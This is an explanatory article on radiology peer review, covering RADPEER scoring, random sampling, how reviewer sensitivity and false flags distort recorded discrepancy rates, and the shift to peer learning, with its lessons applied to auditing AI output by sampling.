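# What radiology peer review shows about auditing expert and AI output by sampling

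## How radiologists check one another's reports

In radiology peer review, radiologists re-read examinations that a colleague has already reported and judge whether they agree with the report. The leading programme in the United States is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002. More than 18,000 radiologists in more than 1,100 groups were taking part, according to the *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017). By 2019, participants had logged 41 million reviews (Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*).

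Practices review only a few reports in every hundred and measure how often reviewers disagree with them, for example in 3% of the reports they checked. That rate could be close to the share of all the practice's reports that are wrong, well below it, or above it, and there is no way to tell which from the rate alone.

Anyone who audits an AI system that writes thousands of medical notes or legal summaries a day has the same problem as radiologists who check one another's reports. Experts can read only a sample, most outputs have no answer key, and the experts also make mistakes. Radiologists have worked under these conditions for more than twenty years and have measured some of the ways this kind of review fails. The ACR is now involved in monitoring both radiologists and AI. Its 2026 announcement *RADPEER QI* describes a successor to RADPEER, and its Assess AI programme tracks AI tools in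 clinical use.

### Reports without an answer key

A radiology report states what the radiologist saw in a set of images and what it probably means, and the doctor who ordered the scan acts on it. Sometimes later evidence shows whether the report was right, such as a biopsy, an operation, or a tumour that appears six months later. Most reports are never tested this way. Surgeons don't operate on patients to confirm that a normal scan was normal, and if a patient with a doubtful shadow recovers or moves to another hospital, it remains unclear whether the report was right.

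When a second radiologist looks at the images and disagrees with the original report, the practice has found a discrepancy, which shows only that two experts differ. An error is a report that is wrong by the best available standard, such as later pathology, follow-up or a panel's judgement. If the original reader called a chest scan clear and the reviewer sees a small nodule, there is a discrepancy. But the reviewer may have mistaken a blood vessel seen end-on for a nodule, in which case the original report was not an error. The ACR's accreditation rules don't clearly separate discrepancies from errors. Under them, a scored programme compares the original report with a subsequent review "or with surgical or pathological findings", so a colleague's opinion can be used in place of pathological findings.

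A small study from Bern University Hospital suggests how much a reviewer's opinion can depend on who the reviewer is. In *Time Requirement and Feasibility of a Systematic Quality Peer Review*, Maurer, Brönnimann and Schroeder had three board-certified radiologists score the same 150 reports. The radiologist with 14 years' experience disagreed with 5 reports, while the other two, with 5 years each, disagreed with 16 and 19. Because all three scored the same reports, at most one of these counts can equal the number of errors, and possibly none does.

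Even a later diagnosis does not fully settle whether an earlier report was wrong. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, a reviewer who knew where each tumour had eventually appeared went back to the patients' earlier scans and scored the old reports on the RADPEER scale. Although the diagnosis was no longer in doubt, the reviewer still had to judge whether the tumour was visible on the earlier scan and whether a competent reader should have caught it without knowing where to look.

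### One review, step by step

RADPEER asks radiologists to record a score for a comparison they already make in their routine work. *Quality care and safety know no borders*, a 2007 account of the college's programmes, states that when a radiologist compares a new study with the interpretation of the previous one, "a peer review event has occurred".

Suppose a patient who had a chest CT in March returns for another in September. The radiologist on duty opens the new scan alongside the March images and report, because change over time is often the most useful information. In March, a colleague wrote that the lungs were clear. The September radiologist sees a nodule and, looking back, can make out a fainter version of it in the March images. The radiologist finishes the September report as usual and then scores the March one. Reviewers in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance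 program*, a pilot study of the same procedure, also looked at the current images, the prior images and the prior report before scoring.

The ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* requires only five items in the record: the group's number, a code for the reviewer, a code for the radiologist under review, the type of scan and the score. Optional fields cover a comment, the body region and, for the worse scores, a reason. The reason can be perception (the reader did not see the finding), interpretation (the reader saw it and misjudged it) or communication. The record has no field for what the patient turned out to have.

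Scores that record agreement or the mildest grade of disagreement go to the ACR with the group's next submission. Scores of 2b and above stay in a local queue until the department's chair or quality committee has looked at the case, and the ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions* allow the group to change the score before submitting it. For these more serious disagreements, the national database therefore holds the group's final score, which may differ from the one the reviewer first entered. The ACR receives codes in place of physicians' names, and only the group knows which physician each code stands for, according to the ACR's *RADPEER* guidance for accredited facilities. The group's chair can see each physician's figures by type of scan, next to those of the group and of all participants.

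Staff may also follow up the case outside the database. Diagnostic Imaging's *The Future of Radiology Peer Review* (2014) reports that staff at the Milton S. Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania discuss any significant error with the radiologist concerned and at a morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting about cases that went badly. They also notify the patient if necessary.

In the ordinary form of random scored review, radiologists re-read a supposedly random selection of their colleagues' old reports and give each a numerical score. Robert Pyatt, then chair of the RADPEER committee, told Diagnostic Imaging that reviewers should not look at a case before deciding whether to review it, and that some radiologists take the first two cases after lunch. Software at Hershey picked cases at random during the working day, though radiologists could decline them. However, only patients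 who have a second scan of the same area can enter the sample, because the new examination prompts radiologists to look back at the old report. The later reader also has an advantage over the first, having seen how an abnormality such as a nodule developed.

### The scoring scale and its revisions

In 2002 the scale had four points. A 1 meant agreement, a 2 marked a difficult diagnosis that a reader would not ordinarily make, a 3 one that a reader should make most of the time, and a 4 one that a reader should make almost every time. Scores 2 to 4 graded how forgivable the miss was, not how much it mattered to the patient. Confusingly, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* follows earlier papers in grouping scores of 3 and 4 as "clinically significant" discrepancies, even though a miss that a reader should usually have avoided may have done the patient no harm.

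The 2009 revision kept the four points but reworded them, so that scores 2 to 4 described a "discrepancy in interpretation". Reviewers also gained a separate suffix for clinical importance, "a" for a discrepancy unlikely to matter and "b" for one likely to matter, which Diagnostic Imaging dates to 2013. The 2016 update dropped the 4, leaving three points, and kept the suffix. A 3 on the current scale covers roughly what 3 and 4 covered before, so anyone comparing figures from before and after the update has to allow for the difference.

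| Score (2016 scale) | Reviewer's judgement | Likely to matter clinically? | Example from the ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with the report | n/a | n/a |
| 2a | Understandable miss | No | 7 mm lymph node on an abdominal CT |
| 2b | Understandable miss | Yes | Subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | Reader should get this right most of the time | No | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
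| 3b | Reader should get this right most of the time | Yes | Skin fold mistaken for a collapsed lung in a newborn, who then received a chest tube |

The newborn's case is an overcall, a finding reported where there was none. The scale counts overcalls as well as misses. The hardest line to draw on the scale is probably the one between 2 and 3, where the reviewer has to judge how hard a finding was to see after having already seen it. In the ACR's examples, a small subdural haematoma (a bleed between the brain and the skull) on a brain CT is a 3b, but it is a 2b if it lies around the cerebellar tentorium, a fold of membrane towards the back of the head.

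The scale may soon be used in a different programme. On its *RADPEER* programme page, the ACR lists RADPEER QI as "coming soon" and describes it as a modern replacement for RADPEER. RADPEER QI combines scored review with case-based teaching.

### Why practices take part, and how much they review

Payment rules are a large part of why facilities take part in peer review. Under a 2008 law, facilities have needed accreditation since January 2012 to be paid for outpatient CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine scans by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, as the ACR sets out. The law itself did not require any check on reports. CMS (2010), the agency that runs Medicare, stated that the requirement applied to the suppliers of the imaging and not to the physician's interpretation of it. The check is instead a condition set by the accreditors. The ACR, one of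 three accrediting bodies that CMS designated, requires every site it accredits to take part in a physician quality assurance programme. A site that chooses scored review must have two physicians interpret the same study, allow for random selection on a regular schedule, grade the findings, have a policy for acting on serious ones and keep summary statistics for each physician. It may buy RADPEER, buy another product or build its own. Scored review was the only option until 2021. The ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* describes the second option, in which radiologists discuss cases without scoring individuals.

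Hospitals also want the numbers for deciding whether a radiologist may practise there, a permission known as privileges. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires them in its *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* guidance to review performance data on each practitioner at least every 12 months and to use the data in deciding whether to continue, limit or revoke privileges. *Focused Professional Performance Evaluation of a Radiologist* gives eight months as the typical interval, with a closer evaluation of the individual whenever the data raise a concern. No rule requires the data to be peer review scores, as Patel notes of both the Joint Commission and CMS in *Accreditations for Peer Learning*. But hospitals do need some measure for each doctor, and Joint Commission (2026) lists the development, collection and use of such data among the medical-staff standards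 that inspectors cited most often in 2025.

RADPEER supplies figures of this kind with little extra work, and since 2009 participation has been able to count towards a radiologist's continuing board certification. The *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* describes the programme's central goal as helping radiologists learn from one another without punishment, yet a score that a colleague enters during routine reading can end up in the file a hospital consults about a radiologist's career.

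The ACR sets no minimum number of reports to review, so each practice chooses its own. Pyatt's practice aimed for 1 to 2% of its volume. Hershey asked each radiologist to score about six cases a day out of 100 to 200, or around 5%, but the committee found an average of three to four reviews per physician per day. Reviewing a much larger share would take far more time. In the Bern study, an average review took 60 seconds. For five common types of examination, which total a little over 100,000 a year at that hospital, Maurer and colleagues calculate that reviewing 1% would take about 12 hours of specialist time, 5% about 61 hours and all of them more than 1,200. They timed reviewers under favourable conditions, with the images laid out in advance, so reviews probably take longer in practice.

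### What goes into a recorded rate

The recorded rate is the share of reviewed reports that the programme logs as discrepant. It depends on how many of those reports are wrong, on reviewer sensitivity (the share of real errors that reviewers flag), and on the false flag rate (the share of correct reports that reviewers mark as errors).

In an invented example, reviewers check 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong. They flag 30 of the 50, a sensitivity of 60%, and also flag 19 of the 950 correct reports, a false flag rate of 2%. The programme therefore records 49 discrepancies, a rate of 4.9%, when 5% of the reports are wrong. The two rates are close only by chance, because the 19 false flags nearly offset the 20 missed errors.

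In general, if *e* is the share of reports that are wrong, *s* the reviewer sensitivity and *f* the false flag rate, then

recorded rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose more lenient reviewers check the same 1,000 reports, flagging only 10 of the 50 errors and never objecting to a correct report. The recorded rate falls to 1%. A much better practice, with 10 errors in 1,000 reports and reviewers who catch every one, also records 1%. An auditor couldn't distinguish the two practices by their recorded rates, though the first has five times as many errors. To calculate *e* from the recorded rate, the auditor needs *s* and *f*. The ordinary RADPEER procedure measures neither, because measuring them requires a set of reports whose correct readings the auditor already knows.

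Both properties may also shift with what the reviewer knows while reading. Blinding means hiding the author's identity, the original report or both from the reviewer. RADPEER does not require either. The reviewer works with the report open, and the record identifies its author by a code, which hides the name from the ACR but not from a colleague in the same workplace. The pancreatic cancer study was stricter. Its reviewers first reassessed the scans without knowing which patients had developed cancer, and one of them received the original reports only afterwards. A software vendor told Diagnostic Imaging that by 2014 practices were asking for blind review in routine work too, though the vendor expected single sites to find it difficult to arrange.

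## The case for scoring a random sample of reports

Supporters of random scored review accept that the best way to check a radiology report is to find out what was actually wrong with the patient. But following every kind of scan to a final diagnosis would take too long and cost too much, as O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski argue in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, so radiologists have settled on agreement between colleagues as a substitute. Pyatt, the RADPEER committee's chair at the time, told Diagnostic Imaging that random sampling is the least biased way to choose which reports to check. Most of the arguments for random sampling concern what a practice can do with the resulting numbers.

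### What a random sample offers

A random sample has a denominator, the number of reports checked, so a practice can calculate a disagreement rate and compare it from year to year. If reviewers check 2,000 random reports and disagree with 60, the rate is 3%. A count of the errors that surgeons and referring doctors report is harder to interpret. If they tell the practice about 60 wrong reports one year and 90 the next, the radiologists may have read worse in the second year, or the doctors may have reported more of the errors they found, and the practice can't tell which from the count alone.

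Reviewers can easily inflate the disagreement rate by accident if they don't log every report they check. In *PEER-TO-PEER*, Flanders, Gorniak and colleagues (2013) list among the common problems of peer review software that radiologists enter the misses they come across and leave out the agreements. If a reviewer checks 100 old reports, disagrees with 2, and logs those 2 with only 8 of the agreements, the recorded disagreement rate is 20% instead of 2%. Staff at Hershey guard against a related problem by keeping mistakes they learn of in other ways out of RADPEER and reviewing them in-house.

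A random sample also includes routine and dramatic cases in roughly the proportions in which the practice sees them. Errors that surface on their own tend to come from unusual cases, such as when an operation shows something unexpected or a specialist goes back to an old scan because the patient got worse. If a radiologist misses a small fracture and it heals, probably nobody ever reports the error. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes how organisers in Moscow drew 23,199 studies at random from the 380,515 CT and MRI scans that municipal outpatient hospitals had uploaded over about a year. Because they drew this 6% at random from the full list, they could apply its discrepancy rate to the other 94% with a calculable margin of error.

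Routine review may also find so few discrepancies partly because its samples are representative of everyday work. In research studies that compare radiologists' readings directly, disagreement can reach 30% or more. The Alberta team point out in their pilot paper that research sets contain more abnormal scans than a clinic's daily list, and that most discrepancies are missed findings, which can occur only in abnormal scans. Readers who miss the abnormality in 5% of abnormal scans would get 4% of reports wrong if 80% of the scans were abnormal, but only 1% if 20% were.

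Case mix can explain only part of the gap. If one ordinary scan in five is abnormal, the difference in case mix accounts for at most a fivefold gap, but 30% is more than forty times the 0.7% that reviewers recorded in Alberta. The same team notes that research protocols also make readers look systematically for a wider range of findings than a clinical report covers, which might account for some of the rest.

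The practical argument is that radiologists will only do reviews that fit into their working day. The ACR points out that RADPEER requires no extra reading. Flanders and colleagues added a review button to the software that displays scans at their large academic practice, so that a review takes as few as two clicks. Faculty participation rose from 44% in 2009, the year before the change, to 100% in 2011, and was 95% in 2012. Over 30 months, 55 radiologists submitted 26,468 reviews and agreed with the original report in 98% of them.

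Flanders and colleagues acknowledge that some of this convenience came from making the selection less random. Their software doesn't select cases, so reviewers decide which of the old reports they come across to score. One radiologist submitted a single review and another submitted 2,613. "Agree" is also the preselected answer, which makes the 98% harder to interpret.

Scores on a common scale also make it possible to compare readers, using the national figures that RADPEER supplies. In the interview with Diagnostic Imaging, Pyatt gave the rule of thumb that radiologists miss significant findings 1 to 4% of the time, so a doctor who misses 1% on MRI is doing about as well as everyone else and one who misses 10% has a problem. Random selection matters here because colleagues might otherwise pick one reader's hard cases and another's easy ones. Readers also have to be compared on the same type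 of scan, since reviewers disagree more often about CT and MRI than about plain X-rays.

### Letting software choose the cases in Alberta

In RADPEER, radiologists ordinarily choose which cases to review. The Alberta team thought reviewers probably skip the most complex cases when time runs short, so in their pilot, software chose the cases. The pilot ran from September 2009 to March 2010 in the outpatient clinics of Medical Imaging Consultants, an Edmonton partnership of about 80 radiologists. Ten radiologists reviewed cases, and 57 did most of the clinic reporting.

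The software randomly picked a case that a radiologist was reporting and looked for an earlier scan of the same patient. The earlier scan had to be of the same type, share either a body area or a billing code with the new one and, for most examinations, be more than four days older. Each reviewer had a daily target of between four and ten reviews, and no radiologist could have more than 100 reports reviewed in a month for any one type of scan. If neither limit had been reached and the reviewer had not written the earlier report, the software asked for a review. The reviewer could do it at once, after dictating the current case, or later. With so few cases spread over seven months, the monthly cap can hardly ever have applied, so it is unlikely to have under-represented the busiest radiologists.

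The software assigned 2,241 cases, and the reviewers scored 1,705 of them (76%). The unscored cases could have biased the results. Reviewers finished 94% of the completed reviews within 15 minutes of the request, which supports the claim that reviewing fits into the working day. They recorded 12 discrepancies (0.7%), 10 of them significant (0.6%). Most were missed findings, including gallstones, an old spinal fracture and a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. In one case the original reader had described a normal part of the kidney as a cyst.

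A quality committee examined all 10 significant discrepancies and judged each to be an error. This suggests that the reviewers raised few false alarms at that level, although the committee knew that a colleague had already objected to each report. The pilot included no similar check on the 1,690 reports that reviewers simply agreed with, so any errors they missed there went undetected. The team also chose not to rate clinical importance because it believed that reviewers seldom have enough clinical information to judge it. As a result, an unchanged calcified spot on a shoulder blade and poor blood flow to the heart muscle both counted as significant discrepancies.

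All 57 of the main reporting radiologists answered an anonymous survey at the end. 88% considered the process worthwhile, 79% thought their scores were appropriate and 65% thought the feedback was. About a quarter had gone back to the literature or attended a course because of a review. The practice had posted the significant cases online, and 67% found them valuable, while 28% hadn't opened them. These are good figures for a programme that grades people's work, but the reviewers recorded only 12 discrepancies, so at least 45 of the 57 respondents had received no adverse score. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how radiologists react to being marked wrong.

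A later and much larger programme produced almost the same rate. In *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016), 66 radiologists took part and reviewers completed 29,044 of 31,293 assigned reviews (92.8%). They recorded discrepancies in 0.69% of cases and significant ones in 0.42%. Missed diagnoses accounted for three quarters of the disagreements. Radiologists were also slightly more satisfied, with 94% considering the reviews worthwhile and 90% considering their scores appropriate.

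With 1,705 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy rate ran from 0.4% to 1.2%. With 17 times as many, it ran from 0.60% to 0.79%, which is about four times narrower, as sampling theory predicts (the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size). Chance in the choice of cases is therefore no longer much of a concern. But the confidence interval accounts only for that chance, and the rate could be steady because reviewers scored in the same way each time, whether or not the quality of reporting was steady. One of the three researchers, Davis, also developed the software and worked for Intelerad, the company behind it.

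### Recorded rates in other practices

The Alberta team compared their pilot with six earlier studies, led by Siegle (1998), Borgstede (2004), Soffa (2004), Jackson (2009), Swanson (2012) and Bender (2012). *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) gives further details of the Siegle and Soffa studies. The table shows the first five studies and the later Alberta programme. The sixth, Bender's, had a discrepancy rate of 3.5%.

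| Study | Setting | Scale | Discrepant | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegle 1998 | Six departments in community hospitals; quality-control radiologists re-read 11,094 cases | Predates RADPEER; shown on its grades | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Borgstede 2004 | RADPEER's own pilot, at several facilities | Four-point RADPEER | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Soffa 2004 | Two radiologists independently read 3,763 plain X-ray examinations | No breakdown by grade | 3.5% | n/a |
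| Jackson 2009 | ACR white paper on RADPEER scoring | Four-point RADPEER | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Swanson 2012 | One children's hospital, in the first year of a new programme | Four-point RADPEER | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Alberta pilot 2013 | Outpatient clinics, without CT or MRI; 1,705 reviews | Four-point RADPEER, plus a 0 for praise | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Later Alberta programme 2016 | Large outpatient practice; 29,044 reviews | Four-point RADPEER | 0.69% | 0.42% |

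Outside Alberta, the discrepancy rates all fall between 2.9% and 4.4%, a narrow range for such different settings. In a study by Harvey and colleagues (2016), groups of radiologists at one department met and agreed on a verdict for each of 11,222 examinations. Geijer and Geijer give its discordance rate as 2.7%, just below that range. Supporters can reasonably take this as a sign that the method measures something consistent. But the figures are less consistent than they look in a table. For the Soffa study, Geijer and Geijer give 3% and describe it as significant disagreement, while the Alberta team lists 3.5% as discrepancies of any grade.

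The studies agree less closely on the rate of significant discrepancies. About two thirds of the discrepancies were significant in the Siegle study, roughly one in twenty in the Swanson study, and ten out of twelve in the Alberta pilot. Alberta's reviewers gave a score of 2, the mildest grade of disagreement, to only 0.1% of reports, while reviewers elsewhere gave it to between 1.4% and 3.6%.

The Alberta team offer several explanations. Their clinics did no CT or MRI, where 2s are more common. Community practices average 1.5 percentage points fewer 2s than academic ones, and larger groups tend to record less disagreement than smaller ones. Individual habits differ too. In the Borgstede study, rates of 2s for individual radiologists at a single institution ranged from 0% to 7.3%. The team also suspect that their own reviewers gave a 1 where a 2 was due. Swanson and colleagues had found reviewers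 doing this, giving a 1 for agreement and then criticising the report in the comments. It would therefore be rash for a practice to read much into a gap of a percentage point or two between its own rate and another's. The Alberta team also state that no objective benchmark exists for an acceptable level of disagreement.

The rate of significant discrepancies also determines how many reviews it takes to find a case worth discussing. The pilot paper gives a range of 125 to 200 reviews per significant discrepancy, based on rates of 0.2% to 0.8%. The upper figure should be 500, since 0.2% is one in 500. The paper's range also leaves out Siegle's rate of 3.0%, or one in 33. Alberta's own reviewers needed about 170 reviews for each significant discrepancy in the pilot and about 240 in the later programme.

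Maurer and colleagues timed reviews in Bern at 60 seconds each. At that rate, 125 to 500 reviews would take a specialist between two and eight hours. The Alberta team asked whether the educational benefit justifies the effort, and called for studies of what peer review costs and whether radiologists read better afterwards. Random review does seem a slow way to find teaching material, but reviews that find no discrepancy are still useful for measurement, because the discrepancy rate depends on them as much as on the reviews that find one.

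### Noticing errors and recording them

The whole case assumes that reviewers notice errors and then record them. They don't have to do so perfectly. Take two readers with true error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and let the same reviewers, with sensitivity *s* and false flag rate *f*, check both. From the earlier formula, the gap between their recorded rates is

(*s* − *f*) × (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

As long as reviewers flag a larger share of incorrect reports than of correct ones, the reader who makes more errors will have the higher recorded rate, apart from chance. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct reports, readers with true error rates of 2% and 6% would have recorded rates of about 1.8% and 3.3%. Both recorded rates are wrong, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to about 1.6, but the order is right. A practice could use such numbers to spot outliers or follow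 a trend without knowing its true error rate.

This defence fails if sensitivity differs between readers or changes over time, and something like this seems to have happened at Loyola University Medical Center in Illinois. Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies* describes how 24 radiologists there switched from entering reviews directly in RADPEER to using a tool inside their image-viewing software. The tool partly randomised the choice of cases and hid the original author's name. The average rate at which each radiologist reported significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% in the four months before the change to 0.93% in the four months after it. Individual rates varied widely, and the effects of convenience, selection and anonymity can't be separated because all three changed together. Still, an auditor who saw only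 the two average rates might have concluded that the department's reports became five times worse in a few months, which is hard to believe.

The error rates in the table also look low. Its RADPEER-based programmes recorded significant misses at rates of 0.2% to 0.8%, below Pyatt's range of 1 to 4%. In *IMAGE INTERPRETATION DISCREPANCY RATES MEASURED BY EXTERNAL PEER REVIEW* (2013), a panel of outside academics found a rate of 3.5%. The panel used a different scale and reviewed different cases, but if its rate held for the practices in the table, their reviewers would have missed, or noticed and not recorded, more than three quarters of the significant errors in the reports they checked.

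## The case for dropping scores and learning from known errors

Some radiologists came to believe that the scores were partly why recorded discrepancy rates were so low. At Lahey Hospital and Medical Center, reviewers using RADPEER recorded discrepancies in 1% of reports, but the radiologist Jennifer Broder found mistakes in her own work that no colleague had pointed out. In *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review*, a 2018 article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Broder said that many mistakes were going unreported. At an earlier RSNA meeting, she had heard the radiologist David Larson describe an alternative called peer learning, and she took the idea back to Lahey. In a peer learning programme, radiologists collect errors and good catches from any source and discuss them as a group, without scoring the individuals involved.

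### The argument against scores

Larson and John Nance made an early version of the argument in *Rethinking peer review* (2011), using aviation as their model. They argued that radiologists were still judging individuals when most industries had moved on to examining the systems people work in. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called on health care organisations to build a non-punitive culture in which staff discuss diagnostic errors openly. Larson and colleagues responded in 2017 by proposing what they called peer learning. Patient Safety Learning's *Peer feedback, learning and improvement* summarises the proposal.

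Part of the argument is that errors are predictable. Larson gave the audience at the RSNA's 2013 meeting several perception exercises, and almost everyone failed them, according to Radiology Business' *A veteran of the peer-review wars shares a novel approach*. People can look at something and not notice it because their attention is elsewhere, so a radiologist who misses a visible finding isn't necessarily careless or unskilled. Many misses also recur. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where Larson had led quality and safety in radiology, most of the cases radiologists discussed were the fractures they most often miss in children. Other errors came from the reporting template, which stated that the bones were normal unless the reader remembered to change the line, and giving the reader a score of 3 doesn't fix the template.

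Scoring may also make people defensive. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, distinguish judging colleagues to find poor performers from coaching them. They consider both necessary, but argue that combining them in one programme harms learning, which depends on trust between colleagues. In their experience, meetings about scored cases often turned into arguments over the score, leaving little room to discuss what had gone wrong. Larson also described radiologists doing the bare minimum and hiding mistakes once leaders made review compulsory.

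Finally, supporters of peer learning doubt that measuring errors reduces them. Donnelly and colleagues knew of no evidence that numeric scores contribute to learning or improvement. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020), which followed a 2020 summit on the subject, concluded that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scored review meaningfully affects radiologists' performance or validly measures it. The Cincinnati department stopped tracking individuals when it found that even the outliers generally had no more than two misses a year. Numbers that small depend heavily on luck. If 30 equally good radiologists averaged one recorded miss every two years, about three of them would have two or more misses in any given year by chance alone.

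Much of this argument rests on experience, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that their article offers no numeric data to support it. They also disagree among themselves about random review. Some of their hospitals had dropped it or were considering dropping it, while others thought it useful for finding particular faults, such as inappropriate follow-up recommendations and incorrectly structured reports.

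### From a submitted case to a change in practice

In one of Larson's examples, a radiologist reported that a child had a supracondylar fracture, a break across the upper arm bone just above the elbow. The child actually had a lateral condylar fracture, a break through the outer side of the bone's lower end. The two have different implications for treatment. Suppose an orthopaedic surgeon notices the mistake and tells another radiologist in the department.

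A radiologist submits each case. Donnelly and colleagues encourage submissions from many sources, including referring doctors, comparisons with older scans, pathology results, clinical conferences, complaints and incident reports. In their experience, random audits rarely find serious errors. The submitter labels the case a "learning opportunity" or a "great call". A great call is a correct reading that another radiologist could well have missed. Some programmes also record whether the problem was in perception, interpretation, communication or something else, but nobody grades its severity.

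Next, someone tells the original reader about the discrepancy. The Cincinnati programme encouraged the colleague who found it to do this in person, and otherwise the programme's leader sent a confidential email. The leader also removed details that identified the reader before showing the case to others. The department had learned to remove them from its first conferences, where Larson saw about half the audience writing down case numbers, either to find out who had missed the finding or to check whether they had themselves.

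A committee or organiser then reviews the submissions and picks cases for a conference, looking for errors that recur, could easily recur or matter most to patients. Donnelly and colleagues hold theirs monthly or every other month. The Cincinnati radiologists tried to cover 20 to 30 cases of commonly missed fractures in an hour, discussing each finding and how to avoid missing it. For the elbow fracture, that discussion may be all the department can usefully do. If the cause lies in the system, as with the template, Donnelly and colleagues recommend assigning the problem to a named person who follows it through until it is fixed.

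Hospitals still have to evaluate each radiologist. Donnelly and colleagues suggest including participation in peer learning among the measures, instead of individual error rates. In Cincinnati, radiologists had to attend five of the six conferences held each year. A separate process deals with suspected poor performers, starting from complaints, colleagues' concerns or an excessive number of misses. Larson told the RSNA audience that trainees are probably the most accurate source on how good a radiologist is, but that is an impression and would be hard to test.

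Not every programme follows all these steps. *Peer learning on a shoe string* (Haas, Mogel and Attaya, 2020) describes a group of 24 radiologists in California who meet by video once a month at lunchtime. Anyone can share a case on screen with the identifying details hidden. Nobody keeps a record, and the original reader may never find out that colleagues discussed the case.

### What practices found when they tried it

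Jason Itri, of the University of Virginia Health System, and colleagues compared a year of random review with a year of submitted cases in one abdominal imaging department. *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, in Radiology Business, reports the results. In the random programme, modelled on RADPEER, 10 radiologists completed nearly 1,700 reviews. They agreed with the original report in 97% of cases, recorded 44 minor discrepancies and found no significant or major ones. In the other, radiologists submitted 190 cases with diagnostic errors for discussion at a regular conference. Of these, 60 were minor, 94 significant and 36 major.

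The random reviews took about 28 hours if each took a minute, as in Bern, and the reviewers found nothing more serious than a minor discrepancy. Submission was the better way to collect cases worth discussing. It is less clear whether the random reviewers overlooked serious errors. If the department produced 100,000 reports a year, the 130 significant and major errors would be 0.13% of the total. A random sample of 1,700 reports would then contain about two such errors on average, and would contain none about one time in nine. But if 1% of reports were seriously wrong, the sample should have contained about 17 such errors, and the reviewers recorded none. To tell whether the reviewers missed serious errors or had few to find, we would need to know how many reports the department produced and have the 1,700 reports carefully checked again.

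*Improving Radiology Peer Learning* (Trinh, Boland and Khorasani, 2019) compared two systems that ran side by side at a large academic hospital for six months in 2017. In the scored system, reviewers checked 4,861 reports and gave 26 a score of 3 or 4. In the other, radiologists used an electronic tool to tell colleagues how a patient's case had turned out, praise a report or ask for a second opinion. Of the 412 alerts they sent, 206 told a colleague how a case had turned out. The researchers counted each of these as a potential learning opportunity, so the rate was 50% of alerts, compared with 0.53% of scored reports, a 94-fold difference.

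Those two percentages aren't really comparable, because reviewers score a report whether or not they find anything wrong with it, but radiologists send an alert only when they have something to tell a colleague. By count, which is a fairer comparison, the tool produced about eight times as many potential learning opportunities as scored review (206 against 26). The difference is even smaller for addenda, the corrections or additions that radiologists attach to a finished report. Trinh and colleagues found 23 through the tool and 13 through scored review, although they report a 41-fold difference in the rates.

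The tool was probably still a better use of time, since 4,861 reviews at a minute each would take 81 hours. But the scored reviews allow an estimate of the total number of discrepancies. The hospital performs more than 620,000 examinations a year, so if the reviewed reports were representative, 26 discrepancies in 4,861 reviews implies roughly 1,700 similar ones over the six months. The 206 alerts can't give a total without knowing how many problems went unreported.

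In other practices, part of the increase came from counting different things:

- Lee, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning to Peer Learning*, report 5 significant discrepancies in the last year of scored review at a Pennsylvania network and 416 cases in the first year of peer learning. But 35% of the 416 were great calls, and the 5 included only discrepancies scored 2b or higher, while the new programme accepted cases of any severity.
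- *Implementation of a peer-learning program in an academic abdominal radiology practice* (2022) reports 16 learning opportunities in about four and a half years of scored review and 52 in about a year of peer learning. Only discrepancies had counted under the old system. Of the 52 new cases, 18 were discrepancies, 5 were great calls and 29 were interesting or difficult cases.

The abdominal practice's old system was unusual in that a group of radiologists re-read randomly chosen cases blind and agreed on an interpretation before comparing it with the original report. They found significant discrepancies in 3 of 172 cases (1.8%), more than twice the highest rate in the RADPEER-based programmes described earlier, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

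In *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*, Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues (2018) tracked how many cases were submitted and what happened to them. After their practice switched, the average number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35. Submissions rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 learning opportunities, and the programme sent cases to individual radiologists 352 times a month, up from 18. The number of improvement projects rose from 5 to 61. The increase in projects is the most encouraging result, because a better scanning protocol or report template could prevent errors by people who never attended a conference, though some projects may have achieved little. Running the programme also took work, and Haas and colleagues put the director's share at 12 hours a month.

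Peer learning can still save time overall. Daniel Kwak and colleagues surveyed 27 radiologists at the University of Chicago Medical Center before and after a switch to peer learning. 70% preferred the new system and nearly 26% preferred the old one. The researchers estimated that each radiologist saved more than 11 hours a year, worth $1,653 in salary or $3,469 in productivity, Radiology Business reports. The Californian programme cost $3,288 a year, for lunches and less than an hour a month of an organiser's time. Haas and colleagues didn't count the hour participants spent at each conference, because participants attended during their lunch breaks.

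### Whether radiologists make fewer errors afterwards

None of these comparisons measured whether radiologists read more accurately after the change. The number of errors in a peer learning programme depends on three things:

errors submitted = errors made × share discovered × share of those submitted.

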